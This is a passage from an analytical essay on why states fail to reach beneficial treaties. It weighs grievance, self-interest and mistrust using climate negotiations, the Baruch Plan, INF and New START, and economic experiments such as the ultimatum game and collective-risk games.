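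The two positions are compatible if people find it easier to believe that others owe them something than that they owe something themselves. A survey of climate negotiators gives some support for this, as they tended to favour equity rules that cost their own side little. But this explanation accepts that a sincere sense of unfairness can block agreement, which is much of what Roberts and Parks argue. Their disagreement with Posner and Weisbach would then be mainly about the remedy. Roberts and Parks want rich countries to address the grievance, while Posner and Weisbach want scholars and campaigners to stop encouraging it.

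The better remedy depends on where grievances come from. More restraint from foreign academics and campaigners might help if they are the ones persuading people that their country is owed compensation, but it would change little if people have formed that belief from their own experience of colonial rule, debt or trade disputes. Posner and Weisbach offer no evidence on this point.

### Fairness and the division of the gains

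One reply to Posner and Weisbach accepts their rule but points out that many divisions of the surplus would satisfy it. Posner and Weisbach agree that the rule does not determine which division to use.

They discuss India as an example. Suppose a treaty creates a surplus of 100 and the Indian public would force its government to reject a share below 60. The other states can give India 60 and share the remaining 40, so the treaty is still possible. If the public insists on 120, the treaty is impossible because the surplus is too small. A demand for justice that the surplus can cover affects how the surplus is divided, but need not prevent agreement.

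The legal scholar Yoram Margalioth therefore suggested that a treaty could both satisfy International Paretianism and be fair. Posner and Weisbach reply that this is possible in theory, but they see no reason to expect it in practice. They also raise an objection to their own position, which is that self-interested states would want as much of the surplus as they could get, so bargaining power, not fairness, would settle the division. They say they do not know whether this is right. Voters might punish a leader for accepting a loss but not for accepting a smaller gain, which would give a well-meaning government some room to be fair.

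The same objection weakens their contrast between limited gains and unlimited moral claims. A purely selfish state also wants the whole surplus, but it should settle for less when the alternative is nothing, while a state that believes it is claiming a right may not. The dispute depends more on whether real governments behave this way than on how large their opening demands are.

Self-interest could even lead a rich state to ask for a fair rule for sharing burdens. Benshalom (2013), in *Rethinking International Distributive Justice*, compares such a rule to insurance. If a long treaty ties each country's contribution to its wealth, rich countries pay more at first, but a country that falls behind its rivals will later pay a smaller share. The United States might agree to do more than China today in return for a rule that raises China's share as China grows. This argument gives rich states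 no reason to pay for past emissions, because a country's past emissions stay the same even if it becomes poorer. It also appeals only to governments that care what their successors will have to pay.

### Better off than what?

International Paretianism compares a treaty with the situation today, and critics object to that starting point. Paul Baer argued that it treats the status quo as legitimate. Large emitters now impose harm on others without paying for it, and a country that considers this harm a wrong will not see ending it as a favour it should pay for.

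The disagreement is sharpest over who should pay whom. A state that expects little damage from warming has little reason to make expensive cuts, so a treaty might have to reward it. In *Climate Change Justice*, Posner and Weisbach accept that very poor and vulnerable countries, such as Bangladesh, might have to pay rich ones, such as the United States. Kelleher (2016), reviewing the book, calls the image "dreadful" and questions the economics behind it. Such a treaty counts as "optimal" only if benefits are measured by what people are willing to pay, and people with little money cannot pay much even to save their lives. If the harm were measured in years of healthy life, it might be impossible to leave every country as well off as before.

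Kelleher also thinks the book criticizes the wrong view. It argues at length that a climate treaty is a bad tool for reducing global poverty. But someone can agree with that and still think rich countries should bear most of the cost of solving the climate problem, because they are best able to.

Posner and Weisbach reply that they do not endorse the status quo, but only assume that it will continue unless states agree to change it. That is a good answer to the moral objection, since a situation does not end just because it is unjust. But the starting point is less fixed than their reply suggests, because states can change what happens to a country that refuses, for example by restricting its trade. Posner and Weisbach count human rights treaties as meeting their rule even though some governments joined in response to threats. If a threat can make joining the better option, the rule allows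 treaties that leave a state worse off than it was before the threat. Poor states could also use threats, if they had enough leverage to make rich states worse off for refusing.

### Whether justice can be kept out

The philosopher Bernstein argues that a treaty without justice would fail Posner and Weisbach's own test, which requires each state to believe itself better off by its own standards. Many people judge their country's interests by religious or moral values as well as by wealth or welfare, so they may reject a treaty defended only as producing the largest total benefit. A treaty that states can justify to one another by shared principles should therefore be more feasible.

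Bernstein takes those principles from John Rawls's *Law of Peoples*, a theory of just relations between societies. It holds that peoples are equal and independent, that they must honour treaties and human rights, and that they have a duty to help societies whose conditions prevent decent government. Bernstein adds a rule for sharing the costs of a climate treaty, which gives priority to the people who would bear the gravest combined burdens from climate change and the measures against it. Negotiators would ask which terms they would accept if they did not know which country they represented.

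The 2014 climate talks in Lima provide some support for both sides of this debate. Many participants wanted rich countries to acknowledge their historical responsibility, and argued that dropping the phrase "differentiated responsibilities" would damage trust. The American envoy, Todd Stern, had said two months earlier that basing the new agreement on the 1992 division between developed and developing countries would be "a deal-breaker". Negotiators kept the phrase and added the words "in light of different national circumstances". Developing countries evidently valued the principle enough to fight for it, but accepted wording that weakened the fixed division. The compromise is easier to explain as bargaining than as agreement on a theory of justice.

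The weak point in Bernstein's case is that she explains which principles reasonable states could accept without showing that actual governments would accept them. She allows that negotiators may have to settle for less than justice requires when the political will is missing. Posner and Weisbach could answer that this concession brings their constraint back. They accept that moral views may change, but think a treaty that is needed soon cannot wait for that change.

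The philosopher John Broome takes a position between the two. According to Bernstein (2016), in *No Justice in Climate Policy?*, Broome thinks emitting greenhouse gases is unjust but doubts that moral appeals will stop people doing it. Broome instead proposes "efficiency without sacrifice". Because emissions cause more harm than they need to, reducing them creates enough benefit to compensate everyone who would lose, including the owners of coal and oil. Governments would borrow part of the money, perhaps through a World Climate Bank. Bernstein replies that Broome has shown only that moral appeals are not enough by themselves. Bernstein argues that they might still be needed to persuade the public to accept a carbon price or a bank that compensates coal companies.

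### What the view predicts

If governments act on their interests, they should respond the same way to $10 billion whether the donor calls it aid, investment or compensation, unless the name exposes the donor to further claims.

If this view is right, states should also accept unfair deals that benefit them, as poor countries did in the smallpox programme. Governments should change their principles when their circumstances change. For example, a country that has grown rich should become less supportive of the rule that the rich pay more.

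In Barrett's model, a state may refuse a treaty that would leave it better off without having any grievance, so such a refusal is an unreliable test of these predictions. In the example, full cooperation would give every country 97.5 instead of nothing, which satisfies International Paretianism, but each would still prefer to leave and collect 99 because it expects the others to go ahead. There would be better evidence of resentment if a state kept refusing such a treaty when it knew that its refusal would end the deal for everyone, since it could not then hope to free-ride.

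## The view that fear of being cheated is the real obstacle

Barrett's example does not involve mistrust. The third view concerns states in an assurance game. These states would rather keep an agreement than cheat on it, but they may end up without one because they doubt each other.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave a classic account of this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which begins with Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, but if one says he suspects another will chase a rabbit, the others become more likely to leave.

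States also face what Jervis calls the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but a navy that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. Fear can also narrow the choices a government considers. In 1903 a British army memorandum compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways near the Persian-Afghan border. It favoured building a railway and did not mention the possibility that neither country would build.

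A grievance can make such fears worse. A government that knows its weapons are defensive often assumes that its rivals know this too, so when a rival objects, it concludes that the rival is planning an attack. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that any nation claiming that the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when no one pursues them.

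Jervis thought governments could sometimes make themselves safer by meeting a rival's "legitimate grievances". His counterexample was Britain in the 1930s, whose leaders believed that Hitler wanted only to correct legitimate and limited wrongs, and made concessions that helped to "destroy Europe". On this view, redress works if the aggrieved state is frightened, but it is dangerous if the state is an aggressor using a plausible grievance as an excuse.

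### How much trust a state needs

Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 4 to each of two states and mutual refusal is worth 0. A state that cheats a cooperating partner gets 2, and the partner loses 6. Each state would rather cooperate than cheat if it were certain that the other would cooperate.

Let *p* be the chance that the other state will cooperate. Cooperating is worth 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) on average, and holding back is worth 2*p*. Cooperating is at least as good as holding back when *p* is 0.75 or more, so a state that sees a 70 per cent chance of its partner cooperating will refuse a treaty even though both states want it.

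In general, the trust needed is *L*/(*L* + *G*), where *L* is the loss when the other side cheats and *G* is how much more a state gets by cooperating with a willing partner than by cheating it. Here that is 6/(6 + 2).

If inspectors can detect cheating early enough to cut the loss from 6 to 1, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 2), or one third. To have the same effect, a side payment would have to raise the value of mutual cooperation from 4 to 14. When the potential loss is large, reducing it can be much cheaper than paying states to accept the risk.

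Trust also has to be mutual. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) point out in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* that a state with a perfect reputation will still hold back if it mistrusts its partner enough. The partner can foresee this, so it holds back too.

Jervis thought the security dilemma depended above all on how much a state would suffer if it were exploited. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear because it was an island, but Austria could not because it had strong neighbours. By this reasoning, fear of cheating should be a greater obstacle to nuclear disarmament than to climate treaties. If others cheat, a country that has cut its emissions has wasted money, but one that has disarmed may lose its independence.

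### A past wrong as evidence

A past wrong can lower trust without causing resentment, because it is evidence of how a state behaves. Suppose a government thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its partner is trustworthy and will cooperate, and a 20 per cent chance that it is untrustworthy and will cheat. Trustworthy states sometimes break promises too, perhaps because of an accident or a change of government. Say they break 30 per cent of their promises, while untrustworthy states break 90 per cent.

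If the partner breaks a promise, the chance that it is trustworthy becomes

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.24 / 0.42,

or about 57 per cent. That is too low for a treaty without inspection, which needs 75 per cent, but enough for one with inspection, which needs 33 per cent. A second broken promise would lower trust to 31 per cent, and then even the inspected treaty would fail. If the partner instead kept its next promise, trust would recover to 90 per cent, because untrustworthy states in this example keep only one promise in ten.

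If the obstacle is fear of being cheated rather than resentment, a past wrong should matter only for what it reveals about future conduct. A wrong done to a third country should therefore count about as much as one done to oneself. Jervis gives the example of Bismarck, who wanted other powers to help him preserve the peace in the 1870s but found that his earlier aggression had made him widely mistrusted. A wrong committed by a government that has since lost power should count for less, and an apology that requires no sacrifice should hardly count at all.

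The theory has more trouble explaining very old grievances. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite Nunn and Wantchekon's finding that people from African ethnic groups that slave traders raided heavily are less trusting today. This looks more like lasting damage to trust in general than a careful estimate of how present-day partners will behave. Such damage is closer to what Roberts and Parks had in mind, although the research measured trust among individuals, not between governments.

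### How retaliation keeps a quarrel alive

Fearon's standard theory relies on states retaliating against those that cheat. The simplest way to do this is tit-for-tat, in which a state cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move, and it works well as long as neither side makes a mistake.

The usual model of this is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player gets 5 points in a round for cheating a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 if both cheat and 0 if only the other cheats. Two tit-for-tat players get 3 points each per round at first. If one cheats by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round, and they then take turns cheating each other, which lowers their average to 2.5 each. Another mistake may restore cooperation, or it may leave both players cheating in every round for 1 point each.

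In the long run, the pair spend a quarter of their time cooperating, half taking turns and a quarter both cheating. Their average is therefore

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

They would do just as well by tossing coins. Making mistakes rarer does not change the long-run average, because each good or bad spell then lasts longer.

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) used tournaments, simulations and mathematical analysis to compare remedies for mistakes in play. A generous player sometimes lets the other's cheating go unpunished. A contrite player who cheats by mistake accepts the other's retaliation without hitting back, so cooperation resumes two rounds after the mistake. Generosity was highly effective against players who had not adapted to errors. Among players who had adapted, contrition restored cooperation even more quickly.

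Contrition is the closest these models come to a state admitting that it did wrong, but it depends on the offender knowing about the offence. Wu and Axelrod studied mistakes in carrying out a decision, which the player who makes them can recognise. States, however, often disagree about whether there was an offence.

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of this kind of disagreement, one state does something peaceful and the other may misread it as hostile. If both can see that a misreading has occurred, two well-meaning states eventually return to cooperation, provided they trusted each other enough to start with. If only the second state sees the misleading signal, they may never return. The second state responds with hostility. The first, unaware of the misreading, takes this as a sign of bad intentions, and its response seems to confirm the second state's fears. The historian Richard English,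 whom they quote on Northern Ireland, describes the result: "Everyone claims to be reacting appropriately to someone else's violence."

Better information does not necessarily solve the problem. In a version of the model where each side remembers only the other's latest move, the two sides still spend a substantial share of the time in conflict, even when misreadings are extremely rare. The rarer misreadings are, the more seriously each side takes an apparent act of hostility, so each quarrel lasts longer. This suggests that states need a way to compare their observations as well as better monitoring.

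### Costly signals

Roberts and Parks hoped that costly concessions by rich countries would restore trust. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that states can reassure each other this way if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

Suppose, using the earlier payoffs, that two states are each only 50 per cent sure the other is trustworthy, which is too little for a full treaty without inspection. They first try a smaller agreement, which multiplies all the gains and losses of the full treaty by the same factor. An untrustworthy state has the same payoffs as a trustworthy one, except that it gets 4 from cheating a cooperating partner and only 2 from mutual cooperation. The two states go on to the full treaty only if both cooperated in the first agreement.

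The table gives the average payoff over both agreements, if a trustworthy partner cooperates in the first one and an untrustworthy partner cheats.

| Size of first agreement | Trustworthy state cooperates | Trustworthy state holds back | Untrustworthy state cooperates, then cheats | Untrustworthy state cheats at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ of the full treaty | 1.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| ¾ of the full treaty | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
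| 1½ times the full treaty | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 3 |

When the first agreement is very small, an untrustworthy state does better by cooperating and waiting to cheat on something bigger, so its cooperation doesn't show that it can be trusted. When the first agreement is very large, even a trustworthy state won't risk it. With 50 per cent trust, first agreements between half the size of the full treaty and its whole size work. At three-quarters, for example, only trustworthy states cooperate, so each state learns whether the other is trustworthy. With 30 per cent trust, the range is only a quarter to a third.

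A suitable first step therefore exists at any level of trust above zero. Kydd concluded in a 2005 book that security-seeking states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". This conclusion counts against the view that mistrust is the real obstacle. If it is right, two states that both want a treaty should eventually get one, and a lasting failure suggests that at least one does not want it.

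People in a laboratory found it harder than that. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) had 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, play Kydd's game for money. The researchers paired players at random and gave each the payoffs of either a benign or a hostile state. Players knew only the probability that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The size of the first round also varied.

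Kydd's mechanism worked only partly. As he predicted, pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round after a medium-sized first round. Benign players sent less than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals when the first round was smallest and nearly 85 per cent when it was largest. But when the chance of a benign partner was only one third, benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even after a medium-sized first round.

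The players had no history with one another and so no grievances, which makes this good evidence that low trust alone can stop willing partners from cooperating. The failure rate may not apply to diplomacy. The players had at most a dollar at stake in the second round and could not talk to each other, whereas diplomats can talk but may have much more to lose.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to give them up. The offer began with a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and a board of advisers led by David Lilienthal. They wanted an international authority to run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry everywhere. OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, recounts that they said nothing about enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

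President Truman was more cautious and, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, refused to give up American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not develop its own. He chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch added punishments that no member of the UN Security Council could veto.

*The Baruch Plan*, Leneice Wu's 1972 study for the US Congress, sets out what Baruch proposed on 14 June. The authority would own or control all nuclear activities that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Once it was in place, countries would stop making bombs and destroy the ones they had. The United States would do this in stages, taking each step only after the matching stage of international control was working (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*).

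Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy all existing weapons within three months, then set up a system of control. He also rejected any weakening of the veto.

Each plan required one side to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its nuclear industry while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the American plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

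An IAEA article calls the failure of the Baruch Plan a "tragedy of mutual distrust". In public, Moscow complained that the plan was unfair. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the UN General Assembly in October 1946 that it was a device for preserving the American nuclear monopoly. The complaint had some basis, since the Americans would have kept their bombs during the transition and would still have known how to make them afterwards.

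Soviet cables suggest that neither explanation is enough. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes how Moscow changed its position that autumn. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser, warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. American delegates were making the same criticism, so on 7 November Molotov suggested adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposals. Stalin agreed two days later. The change improved Moscow's case in the debate, but Stalin continued the crash programme to build a bomb that he had started in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan.

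About forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Stalin may have wanted the bomb because he was sure the Americans would keep theirs. In that case he was acting out of fear, and in the model no treaty can succeed when a state is certain that the other will cheat and that cheating will hurt it. Or he may have been pursuing his interests and would have built it whatever Truman did. The record doesn't show which is true, because Truman never offered to disarm first. There is less reason to think that unfairness decided the matter, since the cables contain no sign that Stalin would have stopped his programme in return for more equal terms.

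### From the INF Treaty to the end of New START

The first American and Soviet limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, covered weapons that each side could count from satellites. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further by banning all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and letting each side send inspectors to the other's bases. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted this difference, though his government could have complained that the burden was unequal.

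Kydd uses Gorbachev as his example of reassurance by costly signals. In 1988 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet armed forces would shrink by 500,000 troops, without asking for anything in return. The struggling Soviet economy and the expense of the army can explain much of this decision. If Gorbachev needed the cuts anyway, they were less of a sacrifice and so weaker evidence of his intentions. They would still have reassured his rivals, since a smaller army is less able to attack.

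The end of the INF Treaty fits the third view fairly well. Its inspections stopped in 2001, as scheduled. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it and accused the Americans of placing launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. With no inspectors to settle the dispute, the United States left the treaty in 2019. American officials also objected that the treaty did not bind China, so cheating was not their only reason.

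That left New START, which came into force in 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range weapons, according to Drozdenko (2026) in *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume. It suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. Drozdenko writes that Russia was trying to use the treaty as leverage against American aid to Ukraine.

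ABC News' *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* (2026) notes that the two countries had previously kept arms control separate from their other quarrels for decades. Russia's behaviour fits tactical linkage at least as well as it fits a grievance spreading from one issue to another, since Moscow wanted something specific and continued to promise restraint on numbers.

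New START expired on 5 February 2026. Four months earlier, President Vladimir Putin had proposed that Russia and the United States respect its main limits for another year. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), President Trump declined and wanted talks that included China. RFE/RL reported that Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, said "a bilateral treaty with only one nuclear power is simply inappropriate".

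Better inspection would not have answered DiNanno's objection, because even perfect Russian compliance would have left China free to build more nuclear weapons. New START therefore gives only limited support to the third view. Mistrust and the war had already weakened the treaty, but the United States let it lapse mainly out of national interest. The two governments do not seem to have given up on arms control. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that they had agreed to keep talking about a replacement.

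### Does verification replace trust?

Inspection lowers the trust a state needs, but it would remove the need for trust only if the other side's cheating did no harm. Jervis points out that even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee that a state will not develop aggressive intentions later. Such a system can still relieve immediate worries and give some warning. Breaking a large agreement into small steps also lowers the trust needed, because each side risks little at a time.

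How much warning a state gets depends on the technology. In 1946 a UN scientific committee found that most of the stages needed for peaceful nuclear energy were also needed for bombs. Lilienthal's advisers did not think inspection alone was enough, so they wanted an international authority to own the dangerous plants. Limits on AI may raise a similar problem, because the same computers can be used for permitted and forbidden work.

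States also have to trust whoever does the checking. The scientific committee found no technical reason to think effective control was impossible. But most of its information came from the United States, and the Soviet member called its conclusions "hypothetical and conditional" because he considered that information incomplete. The quarrel over the veto was also partly about trust. Someone has to decide whether what inspectors report is a violation and what to do about it, and the Soviet Union would not leave that decision to a body it could not block.

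Inspections can create new fears because they reveal where a country's important sites are. Iran, for example, recently complained that its inspected sites were attacked. A state that expects a rival to use inspections to choose targets will see them as an added risk, and may need to trust the rival more before it agrees to a treaty that includes them.

A state can also stop cooperating with inspectors, as Russia did. The other side then has to rely on satellites and older information, which becomes less useful every year. After New START expired, one person interviewed by ABC News expected the United States to have "a less and less precise picture" of Russian forces.

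Strict enforcement may slow the growth of trust. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* describes a tension between inducing cooperation now and building long-term trust. If a state retaliates immediately against every violation, even an untrustworthy partner has reason to comply, so its compliance reveals little about its intentions. The same should be true of a treaty with thorough inspections, which could last for decades without making either side more confident that the other would comply without them.

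## Do people reject deals that would benefit them because the deals are unfair?

A government that refuses a beneficial treaty may only be holding out for better terms. Laboratory experiments can rule out this motive by giving a player a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, so that a player who refuses gives up money with no chance of a better offer.

### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with another. Each gets the proposed share if the second player accepts, and both get nothing if not. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer next to nothing.

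Few people play this way. Cochard and Flage (2023) report in *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* that proposers in the standard game offer 40 per cent of the sum on average and responders reject 16 per cent of offers.

The standard explanation is inequity aversion, which Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, expressed as a formula. If a player gets *x* and the other gets *y*, the player values the outcome at

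*x* − *a* × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *g* × max(*x* − *y*, 0),

where *a* is the dislike of being behind and *g* the dislike of being ahead.

Suppose the sum is 1 and the proposer offers a share *s* of less than half. Accepting would leave the responder 1 − 2*s* behind the proposer, so accepting is worth *s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*) and refusing is worth 0. The lowest acceptable share is therefore *a*/(1 + 2*a*). A responder with *a* = 1 refuses anything below a third, and nobody refuses an equal split, however large *a* is.

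To match earlier experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30 per cent of people have an *a* of 0 and accept any offer. Another 30 per cent have an *a* of 0.5 and accept no less than a quarter, 30 per cent have 1 and accept no less than a third, and 10 per cent have 4 and accept no less than 44 per cent. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combines later estimates from 40 articles. The average *a* was 0.47, which implies a lowest acceptable share of about 24 per cent, but the estimates varied widely and around 40 per cent of them were zero or negative. Estimates were higher when players dealt with one another than when they made choices alone, which may mean that people react to how others treat them as well as to the final division.

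Fehr and Schmidt also calculated that, given their assumptions, even a completely selfish proposer should offer at least a third. Dislike of unfairness may therefore change the terms of a deal more often than it prevents one. A deal fails when the proposer misjudges what the other side will accept, an easy mistake if, as Fearon argues, states hide the least they would take.

### An unfair treaty or a catastrophe

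Suppose a treaty would be worth 80 to a rich state and 20 to a poor one. Signing leaves the poor state 60 behind, so it values the treaty at 20 − 60*a*.

If both states get 0 without a treaty, the poor state refuses when *a* exceeds one third, because 20 − 60*a* is then below 0. By refusing, it gives up 20 to close a gap of 60.

If each state loses 50 without a treaty, the poor state refuses only when 20 − 60*a* is below −50, which happens when *a* is above about 1.17. Refusing still closes the gap between the two states, but the poor state now gives up 70 to do it.

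If the rich state loses 10 and the poor state loses 50 without a treaty, refusing leaves the poor state 40 behind, an outcome it values at −50 − 40*a*. The poor state refuses only when *a* exceeds 3.5, because refusing makes it 70 worse off and narrows the gap only from 60 to 40.

The poor state has more reason to refuse if the rich state has more to lose. If a refusal makes the rich state lose 50 and the poor state lose 10, the poor state ends up 40 ahead of the rich one, and it refuses when *a* exceeds 0.5 + 2*g*/3.

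| Without a treaty | Poor state refuses if *a* exceeds | Share of people who would refuse, on Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Both get 0 | 0.33 | 70% |
| Both lose 50 | 1.17 | 10% |
| Rich loses 10, poor loses 50 | 3.5 | 10% |
| Rich loses 50, poor loses 10 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 40% |

The second and third rows give the same share only because Fehr and Schmidt assumed that nobody has an *a* between 1 and 4.

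The threat of catastrophe therefore weakens both the poor state's motive to refuse an unfair treaty and its bargaining position, especially if the catastrophe would hurt it more than the rich state. A poor state with *a* = 1 would accept no less than 33 of the 100 if both states would otherwise get nothing. It would accept as little as 17 if both would otherwise lose 50, and about 3 if it would otherwise lose 50 and the rich state 10. So an unequal catastrophe is more likely to lead to an unfair treaty than to prevent one.

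This reasoning assumes that the poor state's refusal would cause the catastrophe. Suppose instead that each state would lose 1,000 in the catastrophe, but that a refusal makes it only one percentage point more likely. Refusing then adds 10 to each state's expected loss, and the poor state refuses when *a* exceeds 0.5. A government that doubts that its decision will affect the risk has almost as much reason to refuse as one that faces no catastrophe.

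People also seem less tolerant of unfairness when dividing a loss, as states do when they share the cost of cutting emissions. In the experiments that Cochard and Flage reviewed, each player typically started with a sum such as $10, and the pair had to divide a loss of $10. If the responder refused, each lost the full $10. The possible final payoffs were the same as in the ordinary game, yet responders rejected 31 per cent of proposals. Comparisons within the same studies also showed that responders demanded more when sharing losses.

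On average, these responders wanted to keep at least 36 per cent of the sum, which corresponds to an *a* of about 1.25. That value is just high enough for the poor state to reject the 80–20 treaty if both states would otherwise lose 50, but far too low for it to do so if it would otherwise lose 50 and the rich state only 10.

### When one refusal changes nothing

The ultimatum game gives the responder a veto, which many states do not have. Fehr and Schmidt describe an experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rulliere in which one proposer made an offer to several responders at once. If any accepted, one of them was chosen at random to receive the offer, and the other responders got nothing. By the fifth and last round, 71 per cent of responders were willing to accept zero, and the average offer had fallen to 15 per cent of the sum being divided.

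These players may have disliked inequality as much as anyone else, but a responder could not prevent it by refusing, because another would accept. If states behave similarly, resentment should lead to refusal mainly where one state can block the outcome, as at an NPT review conference. A small emitter that finds a climate treaty unfair has less reason to stay out, since other states will go ahead without it.

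### Groups facing a shared disaster

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2017) describes a 2008 experiment in which Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran Barrett's game, where six players with €40 each must raise €120. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund.

Only about half of the groups reached the target, even though missing it carried a 90 per cent risk of losing their remaining money. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that most of the groups that failed did so narrowly, which is the worst way to fail because the players have already paid. Grievances over unequal starting sums or past wrongs cannot explain the failures, because the players started with equal sums and had not wronged each other before. In the experiments in *Climate negotiations under scientific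 uncertainty*, cooperation was almost assured when players knew the threshold and collapsed when they did not, as Barrett's theory predicts.

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, added inherited inequality to the game. They put 240 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of six, with a 50 per cent risk of losing everything if the group missed the target. A computer made the payments for the first three rounds. In the equal games it took €2 a round from everyone. In the unequal games it took €4 a round from three players, leaving them with €28 each, and nothing from the other three, who kept €40 each. The rich players had more because they had not yet contributed, much as some countries grew rich while emitting freely.

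In half of the games, players could also announce twice what they planned to pay, although nothing bound them to do it.

| | Groups that reached the target without pledges | Groups that reached it with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal start | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The fall from five successes to two is weak evidence that inequality does harm. If inequality made no difference, a drop at least that large would occur by chance about 17 per cent of the time.

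The players' contributions are more informative. In successful unequal groups, rich and poor players each contributed about €20 over the game. In failing groups, the poor contributed €18.17 on average and the rich €12.83. In the fourth round, the first in which players had a choice, rich players gave €3.17 in successful groups and €2.06 in failing ones. Tavoni and colleagues conclude that the poor would not make up for the inaction of the rich.

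This is not quite the same as rejecting a beneficial deal, because equal payments in the seven remaining rounds would have gained the poor players nothing on average, whether or not they felt wronged. A poor player who paid €2 in each of those rounds would end with €14 if the group succeeded. A poor player who paid nothing in a group where nobody else paid could also expect €14 on average, from a 50 per cent chance of keeping €28. By contrast, players in the equal games who paid €2 a round would end with €20 if the group succeeded, compared with an expected €17 if nobody paid.

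The rich players could have given the poor players a reason to take part. If each rich player had paid €17 in the remaining rounds and each poor player €11, the group would have reached €120 and everyone would have been €3 better off than if nobody paid. A rich player who paid more early on was in effect offering a side payment, so the results are at least as consistent with self-interest as with resentment.

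Players' ideas of fairness followed their interests. When Tavoni and colleagues asked whether the rich should contribute more in the active rounds, 90 per cent of poor players agreed, compared with 62 per cent of rich players. Rich players agreed more often in successful groups (75 per cent) than in failing ones (53 per cent), though some may have formed their opinion after seeing how the game went.

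When players could make pledges, unequal groups did nearly as well as equal ones. This suggests that unequal groups had struggled in large part because players were unsure what the others would do, as expected under the third view. Pledges may also have helped by letting rich players show that they would pay more. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that communication helped even in culturally mixed groups.

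### Does inequality reduce cooperation?

Poor players sometimes contribute even when the burden is shared unfairly. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* gave the six players different starting sums, from €20 to €60, and found that they shared the effort unfairly. *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, which studied the same kind of game, also reports disproportionate contributions by the poor.

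Unequal risk may be a greater problem than unequal wealth. In Milinski's game, a player who pays €20 keeps €20 if the group succeeds. A player who pays nothing and faces a 30 per cent risk keeps €28 on average even if the group fails. Players at low risk would therefore need some other reason to contribute. *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (2022) distinguishes differences in actual risk from differences in perceived risk. Differences in perception could divide states that are in equal danger.

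A recent experiment comes closer to showing that inequality causes mistrust. Stringhi (2026), in *Guilt and Fairness*, used a game in which one player decides whether to trust a second, who then decides whether to share the proceeds. Doubling the first player's starting sum reduced the rate at which second players shared from 44.1 to 20.3 per cent, and the rate at which first players trusted from 34.4 to 14.1 per cent. First players also expected less sharing, so the richer players had reason to mistrust their poorer partners. Roberts and Parks's theory describes the opposite pattern, in which the poor mistrust the rich.

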